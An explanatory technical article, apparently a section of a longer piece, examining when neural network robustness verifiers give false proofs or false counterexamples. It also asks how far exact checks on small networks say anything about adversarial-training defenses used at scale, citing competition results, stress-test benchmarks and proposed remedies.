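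The same study included the 2021 network. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly gave false proofs for it, while five other configurations detected the problem.

All these failures require a maliciously built network, in which large numbers cancel in a way that ordinary training is very unlikely to produce. They matter most when a network's supplier wants it to pass an inspection, and are less of a concern for a researcher who trains a defense and then verifies it.

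### Can rounding spoil an ordinary check?

Rounding can also produce false proofs for networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found adversarial examples for PGD-trained networks on images that a complete verifier had proved robust. They had adjusted each image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, so the result shows that proofs can fail at the edge of robustness, but not that they often fail on a normal test set. Szász and colleagues add that the method works only if the verifier and the running network use different precisions.

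A rough calculation suggests that rounding could change the verifier's result for few test images. If rounding changes the margin by 10^−5, and the margin falls by 10 for each unit of L∞ distance, the error shifts the minimal distortion by 10^−6. On the networks of Le and Cao, where the share of images proven robust fell by about 30 percentage points for each 0.001 of radius, that shift would affect about 3 images in 10,000.

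Zombori and colleagues also have evidence that ordinary verdicts are stable. When they randomly changed every weight in the unaltered MNIST classifier by up to one part in a million, the verdict stayed the same on every test image. Changes of up to one part in a thousand moved the error rate only from 4.38% to 4.37%. Rounding a weight to 32 bits changes it by less than one part in ten million. The experiment therefore makes large errors from rounding alone unlikely, though it would not reveal every numerical fault in a solver.

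### Planted counterexamples

Programming errors are a bigger risk for ordinary checks, and they are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. At the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every query in a set about small vision transformers, and no other entrant had a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

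Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, avoided this difficulty by training networks to have counterexamples chosen in advance. One part of the training loss makes the network misclassify, by a small margin, a chosen point near the edge of the allowed region. The other part is adversarial training, which removes the adversarial examples that PGD can find. The researchers kept a planted example only if neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each found any adversarial example in its region. This left 206 hidden counterexamples across 26 models, and any proof of robustness in one of those regions must be false.

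| Verifier | False proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 7 or 10, depending on its settings | Error in a shared library |
| NeuralSAT | 4 or 10, depending on its settings | Error in the same library |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Unknown |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

The shared library, auto_LiRPA, handled average pooling correctly only when the pooling window and the step between windows were the same size, and it gave no warning when they differed. Its developers have since fixed the error. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in how their program works with Gurobi. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou could not process the two transformer models, so they were tested on 186 of the 206 counterexamples.

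No verifier gave a false proof for any of the 137 counterexamples in plain convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks, the kind used in most checks of defenses. That is reassuring, but many queries timed out, and a verifier that times out cannot give a false proof. On the models with one convolutional layer, no verifier verified more than 47.5% of the comparison images, which had no planted counterexample.

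The 2025 competition used 50 new queries of this kind on a ReLU network. Kaulen and colleagues report results for three verifiers:

| Verifier | Counterexamples found | False proofs | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 8 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 32 |

The α,β-CROWN team had proposed the benchmark, so its perfect score is weaker evidence than an independent test would give.

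When the organizers reran counterexamples for these queries on other hardware, rounding sometimes changed the output enough that the network no longer broke the stated condition. They therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once allowing an error of 10^−6. The scoring program counted all 30 false proofs as correct with no tolerance but as errors with the tolerance, which lowered NeuralSAT's points for the benchmark from 420 to −1,500. The planted examples probably cross the decision boundary by so little that the right answer depends on the hardware.

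Outside this benchmark, the three highest-scoring verifiers gave few false verdicts. With the tolerance, NeuralSAT had 17 incorrect results out of about 2,440 in the main track (including the 12 above), PyRAT had 2 and α,β-CROWN had none, but SobolBox, which can report robustness without a proof, had 437. Another benchmark consists of 100 logic puzzles with known answers, encoded as ReLU networks, half with counterexamples and half without. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 correctly.

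### Networks that are robust by design

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, tested for the opposite error. They generated 225 queries about networks designed to be robust, so any verdict of "not robust" should be false.

One of their designs uses pairs of ReLUs that share an input s, such as

ReLU(s + 0.1) − ReLU(s − 0.1)

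This difference is never negative, because the first ReLU always receives the larger number. A network whose margin is a small positive constant plus an average of such differences is therefore robust everywhere, but it is still hard to verify. If s lies between −1 and 1, the two ReLUs range over 0 to 1.1 and 0 to 0.9. A relaxation that treats them separately allows a difference as low as −0.9.

| Verifier | Correct proofs | False "not robust" verdicts | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
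|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the eight false verdicts to numerical tolerances. Some occurred when the radius was 99.9% of the minimal distortion, where a tiny error can produce a false counterexample.

The phrase "provably robust" is too strong for 53 of the 225 queries. For 31 of them, a MILP solver calculated the minimal distortion, so the labels could have the same numerical errors as the verifiers under test. The other 22 use polynomial networks and are labeled robust because a search from 50 random starting points found no crossing of the decision boundary. Such a search can miss a crossing, just as an attack can miss an adversarial example.

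Troxell and colleagues also tested radii slightly larger than the minimal distortion, which exposed a false-proof error in an open-source verifier that they do not name. A robustness query checks whether the attacker can reach any of several wrong classes. When an optional MILP step was on, the verifier checked these classes one at a time but returned only the last result. If an image could be made to classify as a 3 but not a 9, and the verifier checked 9 last, it could report the image as robust. This error can occur without a malicious network and does not come from rounding. The developers have corrected it.

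### Remedies and their costs

Replaying a counterexample takes almost no computation, and evaluators should do it on the hardware and software that will run the network. They also have to decide how to treat an example that works on one machine and fails on another.

A safety margin protects proofs against ordinary rounding errors. To claim robustness at 0.1, a researcher could verify at 0.10001, or require the correct class to win by at least 0.0001. Images just inside the limit can then no longer be proved robust. On Le and Cao's networks, adding 0.00001 to the radius would lower verified accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points. A margin does not help if the verifier has a programming error or the network was built to magnify rounding errors.

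Zombori and colleagues propose disrupting their own attack by making tiny random changes to the network's weights. Changes of up to one part in a billion disabled the hidden mechanism about half the time. When they verified an altered network in which the mechanism still worked, MIPVerify found the problem on 98.3% of test images. An inspector would have to repeat the check with several random changes, or approve only the altered network. This defense addresses one known attack, and the researchers expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

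A second verifier can catch programming errors, but only if it is independent. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on false proofs because they shared a library. The second verifier may also be too weak to confirm the first one's results. On the CNN-A-Adv network, for example, Venus2 could have confirmed fewer than half of the proofs that BICCOS found.

The most thorough protection against a faulty verifier is a proof certificate, a record of the reasoning that a much simpler program can check. For the original toy network, the two-case argument from branch and bound would serve as the certificate. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and recalculates the bound for each, using exact fractions if necessary. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the argument. But a hard query can involve a very large number of cases, and the verifier has to record a justification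 for each.

Certificates were not yet standard in 2025. Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods work only with a specific verifier. Kaulen and colleagues describe growing research, including a 2025 method from NeuralSAT's developers, but treat requiring proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal. The 2026 stress tests still relied on comparing verdicts with known answers.

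A certificate for the real-number network also doesn't account for rounding on the machine that runs it. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the precision, rounding and order of operations, and having the verifier follow them exactly. The proof then applies only to that setup. Covering every possible order would be much harder. They suspect that finding the order with the worst rounding error is itself NP-hard.

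## What does a result on a small network say about the defense in use?

Even a correct proof covers only the network the verifier examined. People who rely on adversarial training usually apply it to networks far too large for an exact check, so any confidence they take from the small experiments depends on an argument that the results carry over to large networks.

### The argument from small to large

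Carlini and colleagues set out this argument alongside their Reluplex experiment. It has three premises:

1. A researcher can apply the defense to a network of any size, including one small enough to verify.
2. A defense that fails on a large problem will probably fail on a small one too.
3. The verifier shows that the defense succeeds on the small network.

They conclude that people can use the defense at full size with more confidence, and they say plainly that this is not a guarantee.

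How far confidence should rise depends on the second premise. In terms of odds,

odds after the test = odds before × P(passes small test | works at scale) / P(passes small test | fails at scale)

Suppose a defense has a 50% chance of working at scale, and 90% of the defenses that work at scale also pass the test on a small network. If only 20% of the defenses that fail at scale pass the test, a pass raises the probability that the defense works to 82%. If 70% of them pass it, the probability rises only to 56%.

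Carlini and colleagues do not estimate these rates, and there is little data to base an estimate on. Attacks have already broken many defenses on full-size networks, so as a partial test, a researcher could apply the same defenses to small networks and count how many fail an exact check. It is unclear whether anyone has done this systematically. A standard verifier also could not encode some of the broken defenses.

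How well adversarial training works also varies by dataset. In the original experiments, it kept 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST but 46% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, Gowal and colleagues measured only 30% at a radius of 1/255. The 4.2-fold gain in distance on a 72-unit MNIST network therefore can't be used to predict the gain on a large photograph classifier.

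MNIST may also be unusually favorable to defenses. Most of its pixels are close to pure black or white, so a network can undo a change of 0.3 by pushing each pixel back toward the nearer extreme. Photographs have too many intermediate values for this to work.

### When the small network is the wrong test

A good defense can fail on a small network that lacks the capacity to use it. Carlini and colleagues note that adversarial training needs a network with enough capacity, which theirs may have lacked.

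Accuracy under PGD helps distinguish a lack of capacity from a hidden weakness. If the small network does badly under PGD, the training failed to make it robust, and little can be inferred about larger networks. If it does well under PGD but the verifier still finds adversarial examples, the defense has made them harder to find without removing them. That is a worse sign for the large network, because the same training could hide adversarial examples there too.

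However, more capacity does not always help. Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks of three sizes against PGD. The largest did worse under attack than the middle one, and they suspect overfitting.

The opposite error is also possible: a defense can pass on a small network while attacks miss adversarial examples on the large version. Jia and Rinard's exact checks of binarized networks at two sizes give some evidence of this. In all four settings, the larger network was more robust, but PGD missed a larger share of its vulnerable images (for example, 66% compared with 51% on MNIST at radius 0.1). Binarized networks have unusual gradients, so the pattern may not hold for ordinary networks.

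Larger inputs could also make the search harder. Suppose PGD finds an adversarial example only if its random start moves each of k particular pixels in the right direction. The chance of this is about 1 in 1,000 for k = 10 and 1 in a million for k = 20, and k can be larger in a large image. An exact check on a small image would not reveal this difficulty.

Verifying networks of several sizes would be more informative than verifying one size. If the gap between accuracy under attack and true robust accuracy stays steady as the networks grow, extrapolating to a larger network is safer than if the gap widens.

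### Changing the defense so that the verifier can finish

The tested network often differs from the one the published defense produces. Using a network with 4,804 ReLUs, Xiao and colleagues started from ordinary PGD training on MNIST at radius 0.1 and added one change at a time.

| Training (each row adds a step) | Unstable ReLUs per image | Average solving time | Attack accuracy (PGD) | Verified accuracy |
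|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 95.04% | 19% |
| L1 regularization | 505 | 22 s | 95.25% | 82.17% |
| Removing small weights | 503 | 12 s | 95.38% | 89.13% |
| Removing little-used ReLUs | 278 | 6.4 s | 95.12% | 91.58% |
| Penalty on unstable ReLUs | 101 | 0.5 s | 95.13% | 94.33% |

The first row covers 100 images with a time limit of one hour each, and the others cover all 10,000 with a limit of two minutes each. The shorter limit partly explains the drop in solving time after the first row, but verified accuracy rose even with less time per image.

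L1 regularization adds the sum of the absolute weights to the training loss, which pushes many weights toward zero. The effect on the verifier is easiest to see in the first layer. If a unit's input on the original image is z and its weights are w₁ to wₙ, then within the L∞ region its input stays between

z − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) and z + ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose z = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. If the absolute weights add up to 8, the ReLU's input ranges from −0.3 to 1.3, so the ReLU is unstable. If they add up to 4 and z stays the same, the input ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, so the ReLU is always on and the verifier needs no binary variable for it.

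Removing small weights speeds up verification by giving the solver smaller linear programs to solve. When Xiao and colleagues set every weight below 0.001 in size to zero, the solving time fell by almost half, even though the number of unstable ReLUs barely changed.

The last step penalizes instability directly. For a ReLU whose input has lower bound l and upper bound u, the extra loss is

−tanh(1 + l·u)

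When both bounds have the same sign, the product l·u is positive and the loss is close to its minimum of −1. For bounds of −2 and 3, the product is −6 and the loss is almost +1. A heavier penalty speeds up verification further but lowers accuracy. In one comparison, it reduced the number of unstable ReLUs by 84% and made verification 65 times faster, while ordinary accuracy fell by one percentage point. Xiao and colleagues warn that too heavy a penalty can also lower true robust accuracy.

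### Does the proof still describe the original defense?

The 89.13% figure is for a network trained with PGD and L1 regularization, with small weights removed. For the network trained with PGD alone, the verifier left most images undecided. The two networks have almost the same accuracy under PGD attack, but that does not show they are equally robust.

L1 regularization may provide some of the robustness. Xiao and colleagues point out that, in a linear network, an L∞ attacker can shift the output by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training has to keep that sum small, and L1 regularization also reduces it. Every network in the table had PGD training, so the comparison can't show how much robustness L1 regularization would provide by itself.

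Removing ReLUs can change the answer completely. Xiao and colleagues replaced a ReLU with zero if it was on for fewer than 10% of the training images, and with a straight line if it was off for fewer than 10%. In the earlier one-ReLU example, the margin was

m(s) = 0.45 + 0.25s − 2·ReLU(s − 0.6)

and the network had an adversarial example at s = 1. If nearly all the training inputs were below 0.6, this rule would remove the ReLU. The remaining margin, 0.45 + 0.25s, is positive for every s between −1 and 1, so a verifier would correctly prove the new network robust. The original network would still have its adversarial example.

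None of this matters to someone who deploys the altered network, because the proof applies to exactly that network. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary adversarial training, because it shows that PGD training can be part of a provably robust recipe but not that PGD training is enough on its own.

When Gowal and colleagues used unmodified adversarial training, their solver could not produce a useful bound. At MNIST radius 0.2, for example, their PGD-trained network had 97.61% accuracy under attack, but they could not report a verified accuracy. Network size was not the main obstacle. Using the same three designs, they also trained networks for certification with interval arithmetic, and at radius 0.1 the certified network had 97.89% accuracy under PGD and 97.77% verified accuracy.

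On the reduced ImageNet photographs, even the certified network, with 1.8 million hidden units, was too large for the exact solver. Interval bounds proved it robust at 1/255 on 6.13% of images, and 9.12% survived PGD. For the adversarially trained network, 30% of images survived PGD but there was no useful proof, so either network could be the more robust one.

Exact results therefore come mostly from networks that are very small or that someone has trained to be easy to verify.

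### What lies outside the verified region

A proof also depends on the threat model, which is the set of changes the attacker may make. A proof at L∞ radius 0.1 covers every smaller radius but does not cover 0.11. It covers very little under other norms. It covers any change with L2 size up to 0.1, because the L∞ size is then also at most 0.1, but it does not cover changing one pixel by 0.5. Rotating the image, putting a sticker on the photographed object and tampering with the network's weights also fall outside the proof.

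Verifying robustness to attacks that change a few pixels by any amount requires a different kind of search, because the verifier has to consider every choice of pixels. An image with 784 pixels has about 80 million sets of three and 2.4 trillion sets of five. *FocusBranch* (2026) introduced a verifier for this problem and tested it on a network with 512 neurons, using only images with no known adversarial example of the allowed size. The verifier proved all 90 images robust to changes in three pixels, taking 0.3 seconds on average. For five pixels, it proved 70 of 79, taking 48 seconds on average.

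Verifiers can handle more realistic changes if someone can describe them mathematically. Kaulen and colleagues list a 2025 competition benchmark in which a camera in an indoor scene moves by tiny amounts, such as a hundredth of a millimeter or 0.00025 degrees. Another benchmark uses a generative model to produce slanted MNIST digits. A proof on that benchmark covers the slants the generative model can produce, which may differ from those in real handwriting.

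The verified region can also be too broad. The safeNLP benchmark in the same competition tests two sentence classifiers adversarially trained with PGD. Rewordings of each sentence are represented as lists of 30 numbers, and the verified region is the smallest box that contains them. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples, so the training failed to make the classifiers robust across most of the boxes. But a counterexample is only a point in a box, and there may be no sentence that produces it.

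Verified accuracy also describes particular test images. A test set of 10,000 images estimates the share of robust images among new ones from the same source to within about a percentage point, but the estimate may not hold for images from a different camera or population. A proof for one image applies to another only if the second lies inside the region the proof covers.

### The reach of verifiers in 2025 and 2026

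Verifiers can now handle much larger networks than the one Carlini and colleagues used, but they can rarely handle ordinary adversarially trained networks at the usual perturbation radii. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on five benchmarks from the 2025 competition.

| Benchmark | Network | Training | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 transformers | Two networks, 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | PGD, with a small certified term for one network | 125 of 200 |
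| CIFAR-100 photographs | Two residual networks, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | Certified bounds used during training | 129 of 200 |
| MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 | Seven layers of 250 units | Standard training and two methods that make proofs easier | 153 of 180 |
| Object detection | Small version of the detector YOLOv2 | Adversarial training with L1 regularization | 61 of 72 |
| Sentences (safeNLP) | 128 hidden units | PGD-based | 1,080 of 1,080 |

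The time limits were short, at 100 seconds per query for the first two benchmarks and 20 seconds for safeNLP. The rules also capped each benchmark at six hours. A researcher studying one defense could allow far more time.

The shares in the table are not verified accuracies, because the designers had filtered the queries. For the CIFAR-10 transformers, they removed images that PGD could break with 1,000 restarts, along with images that a simple relaxation could already prove robust. For the CIFAR-100 networks, they removed the easy proofs but kept some images with known adversarial examples. (NNV, another entrant, reported 190 proofs there, but one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.)

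One of the transformers comes closest to an ordinary adversarial defense. It was trained with PGD at 2/255 and no certified term in the loss, but the benchmark checked it at 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 radius. It classified 59.78% of unaltered images correctly. None of the competition benchmarks whose training Kaulen and colleagues describe checks a CIFAR-10 classifier trained only with PGD at 8/255.

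Parameter count is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of those queries let the attacker change only one pixel, which probably leaves most ReLUs stable. The verifier left 75 of 200 queries unresolved on the transformers, which had less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16.

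Work from 2026 covers a similar range of network sizes. *FocusBranch* tested networks with up to 34,688 neurons. At that size, it proved eight of nine images robust to three-pixel changes, taking an average of 793 seconds. *Cascading Robustness Verification*, which combines incomplete verifiers, still used MNIST networks with 500 hidden units.

Deshmukh and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD at radius 8/255 but verified it only up to 0.008, about a quarter of that, with a limit of 60 seconds per image. Their percentages also call for caution, because verified accuracy for one PGD-trained MNIST network rises from 30% at radius 0.01 to 65% at 0.08. A proof at 0.08 also covers 0.01, so correct measurements on the same images could not rise like this. Drawing new random samples of 512 images could not plausibly explain a 35-point difference either.

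On MNIST, exact checks have been run on networks with standard adversarial training at the usual radius of 0.3, including the fully connected networks that Bosman and colleagues measured. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the closest test so far is by Melis and colleagues, who checked a PGD-trained network on ten images and obtained no proofs.

The models at the top of attack-based rankings are much larger still. RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses, orders its main CIFAR-10 list by accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Many of its leading entries have been wide residual networks with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters. An exact verifier can test a small network trained by the same method, but it cannot yet confirm the accuracy listed for a ranked model or determine which of two closely ranked models is more robust.
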